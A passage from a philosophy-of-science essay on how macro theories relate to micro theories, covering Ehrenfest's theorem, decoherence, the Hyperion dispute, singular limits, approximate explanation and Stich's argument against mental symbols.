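γ = 1 / √(1 − (v/c)²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + …,

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. As v/c approaches zero, γ approaches 1, which recovers Newton's formula. For an airliner, Newton's momentum is too small by about 3.5 parts in 10¹³. At a tenth of the speed of light the shortfall is half a per cent, and at nine tenths Newton's figure is less than half the correct one.

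These numbers are more useful than the limit, because no moving body has a speed of zero and no sample has infinitely many atoms. For related reasons, Rosaler criticizes defining reduction as a limit. Limits often help to show that one theory covers the successes of another, but the existence of a limit isn't enough to show this. The decay formula is a simple example of how a limit can mislead. The relative spread √((2ᵐ − 1)/N) shrinks to zero if the sample grows while the number of half-lives stays fixed, but it increases without bound if the number of half-lives grows while the sample stays fixed. So we can't say what happens "for large samples and long times" until we know how fast each grows.

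*Singular* limits raise a harder problem, because what happens at the limit is different in kind from what happens on the way there. Robert Batterman, who has drawn attention to these limits, accepts that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, in the physicists' sense, but denies that quantum mechanics reduces to classical mechanics or wave optics to ray optics. Boiling is a common example of a singular limit. In thermodynamics, the density of water jumps when it boils. In statistical mechanics, which starts from the molecules, the density changes smoothly for any finite number of molecules, and a true jump needs infinitely many.

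Many philosophers have replied, correctly for most temperatures, that a large finite system behaves almost like an infinite one. But a finite system's smooth curve has to pass through the middle of the jump, where it differs from the thermodynamic value by about half the jump's height, so no small tolerance can hold at every temperature. Statistical mechanics can still refine thermodynamics as long as the domain leaves out a narrow band around the boiling point, which gets narrower as the number of molecules grows.

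### Whether implementation is refinement with no error

Implementation is formally a special case of refinement, because setting ε to zero in the weaker condition and removing the time limit gives the exact condition. But zero is an unusual value, since exact agreement lasts for any number of steps and leaves no error for the micro theory to explain.

Choosing a coarser state map usually won't get us to zero either, although it does for logic gates. Suppose we record the amount of iodine only in bands 1% wide. A sample close to the edge of a band may end up on either side of the next edge, depending on which atoms happen to decay. A gate pushes voltages away from the edges of their bands, but nothing does this to the amount of iodine.

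Calling a deviation a fault implies that the system has a function, but leaves open whether its two descriptions are related by refinement or implementation. An adding machine that gives a wrong sum has a fault, whereas we don't speak of a fault when 54 atoms remain where the smooth law gives 50, since the micro theory leads us to expect this sort of scatter. Yet the broken adding machine obeys the laws of physics too, so its deviations are just as lawful. A system can also have faults without having a designer. The ribosomes in a living cell build proteins by reading RNA three letters at a time and adding the amino acid that the genetic code assigns to each triplet. About once in every few thousand triplets, they add the wrong one. Biologists call this an error, although it follows from the ordinary chemistry of molecules that almost fit.

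Many micro states can share one macro state in a refinement as well as in an implementation, so we can't distinguish the two by asking whether macro states correspond to definite micro states. Schöner (2019), in *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, gives the example of a laser, where about 10²² atoms produce light that a single number, the strength of the wave, describes. Different sets of atoms can be in their high-energy state at any moment without changing that number. A more informative test is whether the macro law ever leads to a state that no micro state could produce. Starting from 25 atoms, the smooth decay law leads to 12.5, but no sample contains half an atom, so the square can't commute and we can rule out implementation. (The exact position and velocity of a Newtonian particle raise the same difficulty in quantum theory.) However, passing this test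 does not establish implementation. Every height and speed in Galileo's law is also possible in Newton's theory, yet Galileo's law is only approximate.

The most reliable sign of refinement is that one needs the micro theory to predict the exceptions. A chemist who knows only the half-life of iodine and the weight of a sample cannot work out how much the results will scatter, because that depends on the number of atoms, which the smooth law does not include. This test needs some care, because people can often patch a macro theory to fit exceptions they have measured. Balloonists could have measured falls from increasing heights and added a correction to Galileo's law, but Newton's theory gives the correction even for heights that nobody has reached.

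Whether the relation is refinement or implementation also depends on the macro description, as the example of floating-point arithmetic showed, and on the domain. A chip implements its program if the domain excludes stray particles that flip a voltage. If we widen the domain to include them, the program will have exceptions that only physics can predict, so the physics of the chip then refines the program.

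## How Newtonian mechanics follows from quantum theory, and where it does not

In quantum theory, a ball never has both an exact position and an exact velocity, so anyone deriving the 41-metre throw from the theory must first choose what in the quantum description counts as the ball's position.

Quantum theory describes a particle by a *wave function*, ψ, which assigns a number to every point in space. (The numbers are complex, so each has a size and also an angle, like the hand of a clock.) The square of the size, |ψ(x)|², is the probability density for finding the particle at x. For motion along a line, the average position over many measurements on identically prepared particles is

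⟨x⟩ = ∫ x |ψ(x)|² dx,

and the spread σ is the standard deviation of those positions. A wave function that is large only in one small region is a *wave packet*. The obvious state map takes a packet to its mean position ⟨x⟩ and its mean momentum ⟨p⟩.

### Ehrenfest's theorem

Paul Ehrenfest published a derivation in 1927, in a paper of little more than two pages. According to *Ehrenfest's Theorem Revisited* (2019), it was the first result to show that classical physics can emerge from quantum physics as an approximation. It starts from the Schrödinger equation, the law by which a wave function changes:

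iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x² + V(x)ψ.

Here V(x) is the particle's potential energy, and the force on the particle is −V′(x), so the force points downhill.

Wheeler (1998), in *Remarks concerning the status & some ramifications of Ehrenfest's theorem*, goes through the argument. Each measurable quantity has an *operator*, an instruction for turning one function into another. The operator x means "multiply by x", and the momentum operator p means "take the slope and multiply by −iħ". The energy operator is H = p²/2m + V(x), which shortens the Schrödinger equation to iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ. It follows that the mean of any quantity A changes at the rate

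d⟨A⟩/dt = (1/iħ) ⟨AH − HA⟩.

AH and HA can differ because the order of the instructions matters. If we multiply ψ by x and then take the slope, we get ψ + xψ′. If we take the slope and then multiply by x, we get only xψ′. The leftover ψ leads to the rule xp − px = iħ. With this rule, setting A = x gives d⟨x⟩/dt = ⟨p⟩/m, and setting A = p gives d⟨p⟩/dt = −⟨V′(x)⟩. Together,

m d²⟨x⟩/dt² = −⟨V′(x)⟩.

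This is Ehrenfest's theorem, and it holds exactly for every wave function. It is not quite Newton's law, however. For a particle at ⟨x⟩, Newton's law needs the force at the mean position, −V′(⟨x⟩), whereas the theorem contains the mean of the force over all the positions where the particle might turn up. To compare them, expand V′ around the mean position:

V′(x) = V′(⟨x⟩) + V″(⟨x⟩)(x − ⟨x⟩) + ½V‴(⟨x⟩)(x − ⟨x⟩)² + …

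When we average this, the second term disappears, because x is on average neither above nor below its own mean. The average of (x − ⟨x⟩)² is σ². So

m d²⟨x⟩/dt² = −V′(⟨x⟩) − ½V‴(⟨x⟩)σ² − …

and the mean position approximately obeys Newton's law when ½V‴(⟨x⟩)σ² is small beside V′(⟨x⟩), provided the later terms are small too.

Wheeler's example is a particle with potential energy ¼kx⁴, which feels a force of −kx³. For a symmetrical packet whose spread is a tenth of its distance from the centre, the mean force is 3% stronger than the force at the mean position. If the spread equals the distance, the mean force is four times as strong. For a ball near the ground, the two forces differ because gravity weakens with height. If the packet is as wide as an atom, and we count only its vertical spread, the difference is about 7 parts in 10³⁴.

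### How fast a packet spreads

A packet that is narrow now may not stay narrow. Take a particle with no force on it and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) packet of spread σ₀, with the smallest velocity spread that the uncertainty relation allows, ħ/2mσ₀. After a time t, the velocity spread has added ħt/2mσ₀ to the uncertainty in position. Independent spreads combine by their squares, so

σ(t) = σ₀ √(1 + (ħt/2mσ₀²)²).

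The spread has doubled when ħt/2mσ₀² reaches √3. This takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for an electron confined to 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. For a one-gram body confined to a thousandth of a millimetre, it takes 3 × 10¹⁹ seconds, about 75 times the age of the universe.

Erwin Schrödinger had hoped to treat particles as narrow wave packets. Schlosshauer recounts in *Classicality, the ensemble interpretation, and decoherence* that the main obstacle was the spreading of these packets. But Newton's laws are still valid for electrons in some states. If an electron in an old oscilloscope tube starts with a spread of a tenth of a millimetre, its packet takes about 0.3 milliseconds to double in width. At a tenth of the speed of light, the electron would travel nine kilometres in that time, and the tube is less than a metre long. The packet therefore barely spreads inside the tube, so engineers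 could safely design such tubes with Newton's laws.

*Quantum Chaos and Quantum-Classical Correspondence* sets the usual tolerance and time limit for the mean values, and also requires the wave packet to stay narrower than a chosen threshold for as long as anyone observes the system.

### Why the theorem is not enough

A harmonic oscillator is a particle on an ideal spring, which pulls it back with a force proportional to its distance from the centre. V‴ and all the later terms are then zero, so the mean position obeys Newton's equation exactly, whatever the wave function.

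Suppose the wave function consists of two narrow packets that start at rest, one a centimetre to the left of the centre and the other a centimetre to the right. Both packets swing through the centre and back. The mean position stays at the centre, as a Newtonian particle would if left there at rest. Yet except when the packets cross, someone who looks for the particle will almost never find it there. The square from the section on implementation commutes exactly under the state map that takes ψ to its means. Although this map isn't contrived in the way that Putnam's is, it fails because the mean is not a position where anyone would find the particle.

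In 1994 Ballentine, Yang and Zibin argued that Ehrenfest's theorem is neither sufficient nor necessary for classical behaviour. Ballentine's textbook, excerpted in Perlego's *Ehrenfest Theorem*, uses the oscillator to show that it is not sufficient. A quantum oscillator can have only certain energies, with gaps between them, so it absorbs heat differently from a classical one. For instance, the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule vibrate much as if a spring joined them. Classical physics predicts that these vibrations store a substantial share of the heat in warm air. But at room temperature few collisions have enough energy to raise a molecule even to the first vibrational energy level above the lowest, and the vibrations contribute less than 1% of the heat capacity that classical physics predicts for them.

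Ehrenfest's condition is not necessary for classical behaviour, because the theorem's correction terms do not depend explicitly on ħ and also appear for a cloud of purely classical particles. If half of the cloud is at x = 0 and half is at x = 2, with a force of −kx³, the mean position is 1, where the force is −k, but the mean force is −4k. The centre of the cloud therefore departs from the Newtonian path for a particle at its mean position, although every particle in the cloud obeys Newton's laws exactly. A broad quantum packet may therefore fail Ehrenfest's condition and still match classical mechanics, if we compare it with a cloud instead of a single particle.

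*The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe* (2008) criticises the derivation on different grounds. The derivation assumes in advance that position will behave classically, and it covers only measurements on an isolated system with few degrees of freedom. On this view, classical behaviour needs to be explained rather than assumed. Real objects are also never isolated, and their interaction with their surroundings matters a great deal.

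### Decoherence

Suppose a particle's wave function is an equal mixture of a packet L on the left and a packet R on the right, ψ = (L + R)/√2. Such a sum is a *superposition*. The probability density is

|ψ|² = ½|L|² + ½|R|² + (a cross term that multiplies L by R).

The cross term makes the particle more likely to appear where the angles of L and R agree, and less likely where they are opposed. This effect is called *interference*. If the particle were on one side or the other and we didn't know which, there would be no cross term.

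Now let a photon bounce off the particle. The photon's state afterwards depends on where the particle was, so call it E_L or E_R. The joint state becomes (L E_L + R E_R)/√2. If E_L and E_R differ, neither the particle nor the photon has a wave function of its own. In measurements of the particle alone, the cross term is now multiplied by the inner product of E_L and E_R, which is 1 if the two states are identical and 0 if a measurement on the photon could tell them apart with certainty. If the inner product is 0.9 for each photon, a hundred photons multiply the cross term by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. This loss of interference through interaction with the surroundings is called *decoherence*. *Decoherence, chaos, quantum-classical correspondence, and the algorithmic arrow of time* (Zurek, 1998) compares it to a logic gate that copies a bit from the object into its environment.

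Air, light and dust bounce off objects at particular places, so they mostly record positions. Superpositions of widely separated positions therefore lose their interference very quickly, while narrow wave packets survive. Decoherence thus explains why position behaves classically and most other quantities in quantum theory do not, which partly addresses the objection that Ehrenfest's derivation assumes position as its variable.

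Decoherence does not explain why a measurement has one outcome. The joint state still contains both L and R, but a person who looks will find the particle on only one side. Zurek himself calls such a joint state the cause of the measurement problem. Schlosshauer calls what decoherence produces an "improper" ensemble. It gives the same local probabilities as a collection of particles, some on the left and some on the right, but it is not such a collection.

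Physicists disagree about what to add. Some hold that the wave function collapses to one packet. In Hugh Everett's interpretation, both packets are real, in separate *branches* of the world. In David Bohm's, the wave function guides particles that always have definite positions. *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015), by Rosaler, sets out how to recover classical behaviour from decoherence without choosing among these interpretations. Leaving that choice open is reasonable if Newton's mechanics only has to predict what we will see once an outcome has occurred. But a complete derivation of a single definite path from the quantum laws needs one of the interpretations as an extra premise.

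### The dispute over Hyperion

Such worries apply even to a moon. Saturn's gravity makes its moon Hyperion, an irregular body about 400 kilometres long, tumble chaotically. Zurek assumes that any small difference in its motion grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 42 days. At that rate, an astronomer who knows Hyperion's orientation to within one degree will lose track of it in less than six months.

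Chaos also stretches wave packets. As the packet narrows in momentum, the uncertainty relation forces it to widen in position, and it does so exponentially. If λ is the rate of growth, Δp₀ the initial spread in momentum and χ the distance over which the force changes noticeably, Zurek's breakdown time is

t = (1/λ) ln(Δp₀ χ / ħ).

He calculates that an isolated Hyperion would be in a superposition of very different orientations after about 20 years. The time is so short because it depends on a logarithm. Hyperion's rotation is roughly 10⁵⁷ times larger than the scale set by ħ, but the natural logarithm of 10⁵⁷ is only 131, and multiplying that by the chaos timescale of 42 days gives 15 years. If ħ were a thousand times smaller, the result would be only ten months longer. (*Copenhagen Quantum Mechanics* (2015) puts the chaos timescale nearer 100 days, which would give 36 years.) Without chaos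 the times are far longer. Zhao and Wu (2019), in *Quantum-classical correspondence in integrable systems*, estimate that the Earth's motion around the Sun, taken by itself, would stay classical for 10²⁶ times the age of the solar system.

Hyperion is far older than 20 years, yet nobody has observed it in a superposition of orientations. Zurek argues that Hyperion constantly interacts with its surroundings, and the resulting decoherence destroys the superposition as fast as chaos creates it.

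Wiebe and Ballentine (2005), in *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion*, rejected this explanation. They pointed out that decoherence does not make the overall distribution of positions any narrower, so if Ehrenfest's condition were the test, Hyperion would fail it with or without an environment. In their view the comparison should be between quantum probabilities and the probabilities for a cloud of classical moons. They modelled a satellite that spins about an axis at right angles to its orbit, and solved its Schrödinger equation for different values of

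β = ħT/I,

where T is the orbital period and I the moment of inertia, a measure of how hard the body is to turn. They then compared the results with a million or more simulated classical satellites. The difference between the quantum and classical averages of the spin grew exponentially at first, as Zurek's argument requires. After about six orbits, however, it stopped growing. The maximum difference shrank roughly as β^(2/3) when they made β smaller.

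Hyperion's β is about 9 × 10⁻⁵⁸. Wiebe and Ballentine's scaling rule then gives a largest difference in average spin of about 5 × 10⁻³⁷, on a scale where their simulated satellites averaged around 8. This is a long extrapolation, since their smallest values of β were around a thousandth, more than fifty orders of magnitude larger than Hyperion's. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact exponent. Even if the difference shrank only as β^(1/10), it would be far below a thousandth. *The Approach to Classical Chaos in an Anharmonic Quantum Oscillator* (Zibin, 1995) had already reported something similar in a different chaotic system, where the packet soon spread out but classical statistics still described it accurately.

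In Wiebe and Ballentine's model, the quantum and classical averages agree, but the quantum distribution has a very fine ripple on top of the smooth classical one. As β shrinks, the ripple gets finer but not weaker. To detect it on Hyperion, an instrument would have to resolve the rotation rate to about 10⁻⁶⁰ radians per second. A very small amount of decoherence removes the ripple. Interplanetary dust with about 40 grains per cubic kilometre would be enough to reduce the total difference between the two distributions to around 10⁻¹⁰. Wiebe and Ballentine concluded that decoherence is "not essential" to classical behaviour, because it destroys a structure nobody could have observed.

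Schlosshauer replied that the two sides were answering different questions. Wiebe and Ballentine treat a wave function only as a summary of probabilities for a collection of similar systems, so a superposition of orientations poses no problem for them from the start. They also compare a single quantity, the spin, which has a classical counterpart. If Hyperion were isolated, a different measurement, one with no classical counterpart, could in principle reveal the superposition. Decoherence explains why nobody can make that measurement in practice.

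In the terms used here, they disagree about what the macro state is. If it is a probability distribution over tumbling motions, Wiebe and Ballentine have good numerical evidence for an approximate derivation that has no time limit and needs no environment. If it is the orientation of one moon, which is how most people understand Newton's mechanics, their calculation does not provide it, because a distribution spread over all orientations doesn't specify which one the moon has. Decoherence comes closer by producing narrow packets that each follow a nearly Newtonian path for a while, but it doesn't explain why we see only one.

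### The limit of small ħ

Textbooks often summarize the subject by saying that quantum mechanics turns into classical mechanics as ħ approaches zero. (Since ħ is a constant, this means that ħ becomes small compared with quantities like a body's angular momentum.) The physicist Michael Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, objected that this limit is singular. One of his examples is two overlapping beams. Their combined intensity varies across a screen as

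1 + cos(2πx/d),

where the distance d between bright fringes is proportional to ħ. At almost any fixed point, the intensity keeps swinging between 0 and 2 as ħ shrinks, and never settles on the classical value of 1.

When beams of one-gram bodies moving at a metre per second cross at an angle of a thousandth of a radian, the fringe spacing d is about 7 × 10⁻²⁸ metres. A detector as wide as an atom averages over so many fringes that its reading differs from 1 by at most 2 parts in 10¹⁸. The average over any detector therefore has a limit, even though the intensity at a point does not. Hyperion's ripple behaves the same way.

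The result also depends on which limit we take first, small ħ or long times. An isolated quantum system in a confined space moves as a sum of regular oscillations, so over a long enough time it cannot be chaotic in the classical sense, however small ħ is. If we instead fix the time and then let ħ shrink, we get chaos. In *Singular Limits*, Berry (2002) describes decoherence as suppressing "the quantum suppression of chaos", so he does not regard the singular limit as a reason to doubt classical predictions. He values such limits because they lead to new physics.

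Batterman draws a stronger conclusion from them. His best examples come from light, where ray theory is the short-wavelength limit of wave theory. Rays reflected inside a cup gather along a bright curve, a *caustic*, and ray theory makes the brightness there infinite. In wave theory, fringes appear beside the curve, and its brightness is finite but grows as the wavelength shrinks. A wavelength a thousand times shorter makes the curve about ten times brighter. According to the review of *The Devil in the Details* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Batterman places these patterns in a borderland between the two theories. They have the shape of the ray caustic but consist of wave fringes. He argues that explaining them takes concepts from both theories, and he counts this against reduction.

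This shows that the wave equation on its own is a poor guide to what to look for near a caustic, but not that ray theory lacks an approximate derivation elsewhere. We can leave out a narrow band around the caustic, as we did around the boiling point of water, and the band gets thinner as the wavelength shrinks. *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) also disputes that explanation must fail when a limit is singular. It describes an oscillator whose large-scale behaviour is completely explained by its basic equation, even though the limit connecting the two is singular.

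### One system at a time

In *'Formal' vs. 'Empirical' Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015), Rosaler asks separately whether a mathematical operation turns the equations of quantum theory into those of classical mechanics, and whether quantum theory can account for every real situation in which classical mechanics works. A singular limit as ħ goes to zero counts against a positive answer to the first question, but it does not settle the second, because no real system has ħ equal to zero.

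Rosaler therefore starts with a single physical system, such as a particular planet, and compares its quantum model with its Newtonian model. Reduction between whole theories then consists of many such comparisons. He provides a template to make this practical, and *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* develops it for large bodies whose centres of mass interact through a fixed potential. The environment divides the wave function into branches in which each body has a narrow packet. Within a branch, the centre of the packet stays close to a Newtonian path, by Ehrenfest's theorem, and decoherence prevents the packet from spreading coherently over large distances. The state map takes the position from the packet in a given branch on Everett's interpretation, and from the actual position of the particles, which stay inside one of the packets, on Bohm's.

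To use the template, one must specify the masses, forces, environment, tolerance and length of time. The template does not guarantee that Newton's laws hold for "large objects" in general, so a new kind of system needs a new check. A person using Newton's laws needs a check of the individual case anyway. A single theorem connecting the two theories may not exist. Klein (2012) finds that, apart from a few special potentials and states, the Schrödinger equation for one particle does not turn into Newton's equation when ħ goes to zero.

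### Tunnelling and interference

If a Newtonian ball lacks the energy to get over a hill, it rolls back. A quantum particle has some chance of appearing on the other side, which is called *tunnelling*. For a barrier of width L and an energy shortfall E, the chance is roughly

e^(−2κL), with κ = √(2mE)/ħ.

In a scanning tunnelling microscope, electrons cross the gap between a metal tip and a surface, although they have about 4.5 electronvolts less energy than classical mechanics requires. Widening the gap by 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, cuts the current to about a ninth, which is why the instrument can register single atoms. If a one-gram ball is a millionth of a joule short of the energy needed to pass a centimetre-thick barrier, its probability of crossing has about 4 × 10²⁷ zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

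The derivation of Newton's law indicates that the law will fail here. The force changes greatly across the width of the electron's packet at the edge of the barrier, so the correction terms are not small. The collision then splits the packet into a reflected part and a transmitted part, and the packet's mean position lies between them, where the electron will not be found.

Like the oscillator with two packets, interference lies outside the domain of Newton's laws because no single path describes both parts. Large size does not always prevent interference. Experimenters in Vienna have observed it with molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which they had to keep in a very good vacuum so that collisions with stray gas would not leave a record of the large molecules' positions. In ordinary air, the same molecules would show no interference. The domain of Newton's laws thus depends on an object's surroundings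 as well as its mass, which Newton's theory gives no reason to expect.

### Whether quantum states implement classical mechanics

The philosopher of physics David Wallace's account of the classical limit makes this example look less like a contrast with computers. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), he says that one theory *instantiates* another over some domain if a fairly simple map takes histories that obey the first theory to histories that approximately obey the second. Wallace, who defends Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, regards a planet as a pattern in the quantum state, and within the domain that pattern has the structure that classical mechanics describes. A chip is related to its program in much the same way. In both cases a state map picks out a structure that the lower level really has, and the same structure could occur in other materials. If that is right, Rumelhart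 and McClelland's example from physics resembles the Pascal analogy they wanted to replace.

One reply is that Wallace's definition contains the word "approximately". A chip satisfies it with zero error and a planet with a small one, so instantiation covers both implementation and refinement. The planet would be a case of implementation only if a state map removed the error. Dividing positions and velocities into cells would not remove it, just as recording iodine in bands did not, because two packets that start in the same cell with slightly different velocities will eventually be in different cells.

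More recently, Steeger and Feintzeig (2021), in *Is the classical limit "singular"?*, argue against Berry and Batterman that one can, in a precise sense, recover classical mechanics exactly using only quantum mechanics and the way it behaves under changes of scale. They use a mathematical framework that joins the quantum theories for different values of ħ to a classical theory at ħ = 0. There xp − px is zero, so a particle can have both an exact position and an exact momentum. They also argue that the structure of the quantum theory determines the structure of the classical one, which would make the derivation a better explanation than a lucky numerical match.

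However, their exact result holds in the limit where β goes to zero. For Hyperion, β is about 10⁻⁵⁷, not zero, so Hyperion has no exact orientation and spin, and Newton's mechanics describes it only approximately. Wallace may still be right that an approximate pattern in a quantum state is as real as anything else we call an object, but this would not make the relation exact.

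## What an approximate derivation permits

Hyperion has no exact orientation, but an astronomer who wants to know which side of it will face Saturn next week uses Newton's laws and ignores quantum theory. Smolensky justified this practice in his reply to commentators on his 1988 article. His "Principle of Approximate Explanation" applies when a micro theory implies that the laws of a macro theory hold approximately in a range of circumstances C. We may then use the macro theory to explain what happens in C, as long as we accept that the explanations are approximate. He added that we should not expect to find any other explanation for most phenomena in C.

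The principle covers only explanation, and it leaves out a condition even for that. People also use macro theories to predict events and to decide what to change. A derivation good enough for one of these purposes may not be good enough for the others.

### Predicting, explaining and intervening

Someone who wants only to predict with a law needs to know only a bound on its error in the case at hand. For a stone dropped from a 100-metre tower without air resistance, Galileo's law gets the fall time wrong by 60 microseconds. The error grows as the height to the power 3/2, so from ten kilometres it is 60 milliseconds. Someone who needs the time to a hundredth of a second can therefore use the law at the tower but not at ten kilometres.

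Explanation requires more than prediction. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, ties it to how the outcome would have differed if the circumstances had been different. We could use a record of a thousand falls from one window to predict the next fall from that window as well as we could with Galileo's law, but only the law implies that a fall from twice the height takes 1.41 times as long. Such a dependence should also survive changes in the background conditions, a property Woodward calls *stability*. Smolensky's principle omits the condition that the changed circumstances an explanation appeals to must also lie within C. We can use Galileo's law to explain how long a fall from a tower takes by the height of the fall, but not if the explanation also includes a claim about what would happen at 400 kilometres.

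Choosing an intervention requires knowing what acting on the macro variable will do. According to Woodward, X causes Y in given background conditions if some intervention that changed X would also change Y. In one of his examples, smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, neither of which causes the other. Yellow fingers therefore predict fairly well who will get lung cancer, but cleaning them would not change anyone's risk of the disease.

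A further difficulty is that there are usually many ways to set a macro variable. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. If LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, advice to lower total cholesterol by 20 points is ambiguous, because lowering LDL would help the patient and lowering HDL would do harm. This cannot happen in an implementation, where the square commutes for every micro state in the domain. In a refinement, the derivation has to cover the micro states that the intervention produces. For example, a flame and a beam of fast atoms can raise the average molecular energy of a gas by the same amount. But the derivation of the gas law assumes that molecules move equally in all directions, so after the beam the law fails until collisions have evened out the motion.

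### What a close fit leaves open

David Touretzky, one of the commentators, raised the example of a thermostat whose switch bounces. Suppose it flickers for up to a second whenever the room passes the set temperature, which happens four times an hour. The rule "the heating is on when the room is colder than the setting" is then wrong for at most four seconds an hour, and someone checking at random moments would find it right about 99.9% of the time. If the thermostat is moved beside a door, where draughts push the air past the set temperature twice a second, the switch never settles and the rule is useless. No number of checks in the original location would have revealed this.

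Smolensky answered Touretzky by writing down equations for the bouncing and deriving the rule from them as an approximation. The derivation should also establish the rule's limits by specifying how long the flickering lasts after each crossing and which conditions, such as rapid swings in temperature, stop the rule from appearing at all.

Statistics can extend a record of success to new cases if they come from the same source as the old ones. If a rule passes 500 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.6% of the cases we were sampling. That figure does not apply to the draughty door. A good record helps even less with explanation and intervention. If every future cancer patient had yellow fingers and nobody else did, yellow fingers would predict cancer perfectly, but scrubbing them clean would still have no effect on the cancer.

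### Errors over many steps

Suppose a macro rule is right about each step of a process 98% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it gets a chain of 50 steps entirely right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

For 100 steps the chance is 13%. To get 98% of the 50-step chains right, the rule could fail only about once in 2,500 steps.

Some tests of language models measure the success rate for single steps. Unless errors are assumed to be independent, a rate of about 98% per step is compatible with getting anywhere from 0 to 98% of 50-step chains right. The rule gets 98% of chains right if all the errors fall in the same 2% of them, and none right if every chain contains exactly one error.

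The calculation also assumes that a process that has left the predicted path stays off it. Some errors are corrected along the way, as when a navigator who estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading also takes bearings on lighthouses. Suppose that a process on the predicted path has a 2% chance of leaving it at each step, as before, but an even chance of returning at each later step. In the long run it is off the path about 4% of the time. The rule therefore gives the right state at step 50 in about 96% of runs, although nearly two thirds of runs leave the path at least once by then.

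Logic gates correct voltages this way, and people do the same with text. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) includes a sentence full of wrong vowels that any copy editor would have corrected if Dennett had not wanted the errors printed. But correction improves the fit of a macro rule only if it returns the system to the state the rule predicts. A spelling checker fails to do this when it changes an unusual surname into a common word.

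### Why the less accurate account may explain more

Putnam, who argued that rocks implement every automaton, also devised a well-known example in favour of macro explanations. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the board and the peg are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face is 1.33 inches. In principle, someone could instead calculate from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board that no push gets the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought that this deduction was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it includes so many irrelevant facts that the few relevant ones are hard to pick out.

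The geometry also shows what would have happened with other pegs. Whether made of oak or steel, a peg with sides shorter than 0.71 inches would have passed through both holes, and one with sides longer than an inch would have passed through neither. The particle calculation covers only one oak peg, and someone would have to repeat it for the other pegs to get these results.

No real peg is perfectly rigid, so the geometrical account is only approximate. But to fit the round hole, the peg's diagonal would have to shrink by about 25%, and steel starts to deform permanently at well under 1%. An approximate theory can give exactly the right answer to a yes-or-no question when the margin is much larger than the error.

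Woodward discusses Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that the scarlet colour caused the pecking is true but leaves out that maroon would have caused it too, whereas saying that the red colour caused it gives the whole pattern. Woodward grants that a complete list of shades, marked to show which ones make the pigeon peck, contains the same information and is only less economical. His argument therefore permits the coarse variable but does not require it.

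Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that this approach can recommend explanations so general that they are nearly empty. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. "It saw red, or someone tickled it, or someone stimulated it" covers every case but hardly explains why the pigeon pecked just now. Woodward responds that we have to distinguish three separate variables from a single variable that combines them, because separate variables still let us record which one was at work.

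Another objection is that we prefer macro explanations only because we are bad at calculating, and that with unlimited computing power, physics would answer every question that economics answers, and more. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show what the phenomenon depends on, and that a derivation that exists only in principle doesn't do this. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on. Woodward's account of what scientists are after is fair, but someone who thinks we need macro theories only because of our limitations could accept all of it.

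Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* answers the objection better. Once we fix the macro variables, further micro detail may make no difference to the effect. If we fix the peg's shape, size and rigidity, it doesn't matter where any particular atom is, even to a being that could track every atom. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea to allow partial irrelevance, where some micro details still matter. The irrelevance is complete in an implementation, but holds only to within the tolerance in a refinement.

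### Stich's argument against symbols

A macro theory can be useful for all these purposes and still mention things that do not exist. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, one of the 1988 commentaries, argued that this is the case with mental symbols. ("Connectionism" is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks.) He assumed for the sake of argument that Smolensky's project would succeed. His reasoning was roughly this:

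1. Exact laws of thought hold only at the level of the network. Generalizations about symbols are approximations that work in limited conditions.
2. Symbolic theory therefore stands to network theory as classical mechanics stands to quantum mechanics.
3. If quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is false. So symbolic theory is false too.
4. The entities of a false theory do not exist if everything in the theory that replaces it is fundamentally different from them.
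5. Everything in a network is fundamentally different from a symbol.
6. So mental symbols do not exist.

Stich knew that false theories often describe real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there were none. Antoine Lavoisier had explained heat as caloric, an elastic fluid that permeates all bodies. The kinetic theory explains heat by the motion of molecules and contains nothing like a fluid, so caloric was rejected along with Lavoisier's theory. Stich therefore had to show that symbols are more like caloric than like planets.

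Stich pointed out that symbolic models treat symbols as separate items that a system can add, remove and rearrange. If someone stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante, the model adds a "not" to a stored structure. If someone learns what an echidna is, the model gains a new symbol. Retraining a network to give the new answers changes weights throughout it. No group of units stands for the hippie's touching the debutante both before and after retraining, and no group comes to stand for echidnas. Stich admitted that philosophers have no accepted criterion for when a difference is deep enough to rule an entity out, so his conclusion was "bound to be a judgment call".

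Someone could avoid the charge of falsehood by asserting only a corrected symbolic theory, as Schaffner did with Galileo's law. But this would not show that symbols exist, which is the more important part of the dispute.

### Replies to Stich

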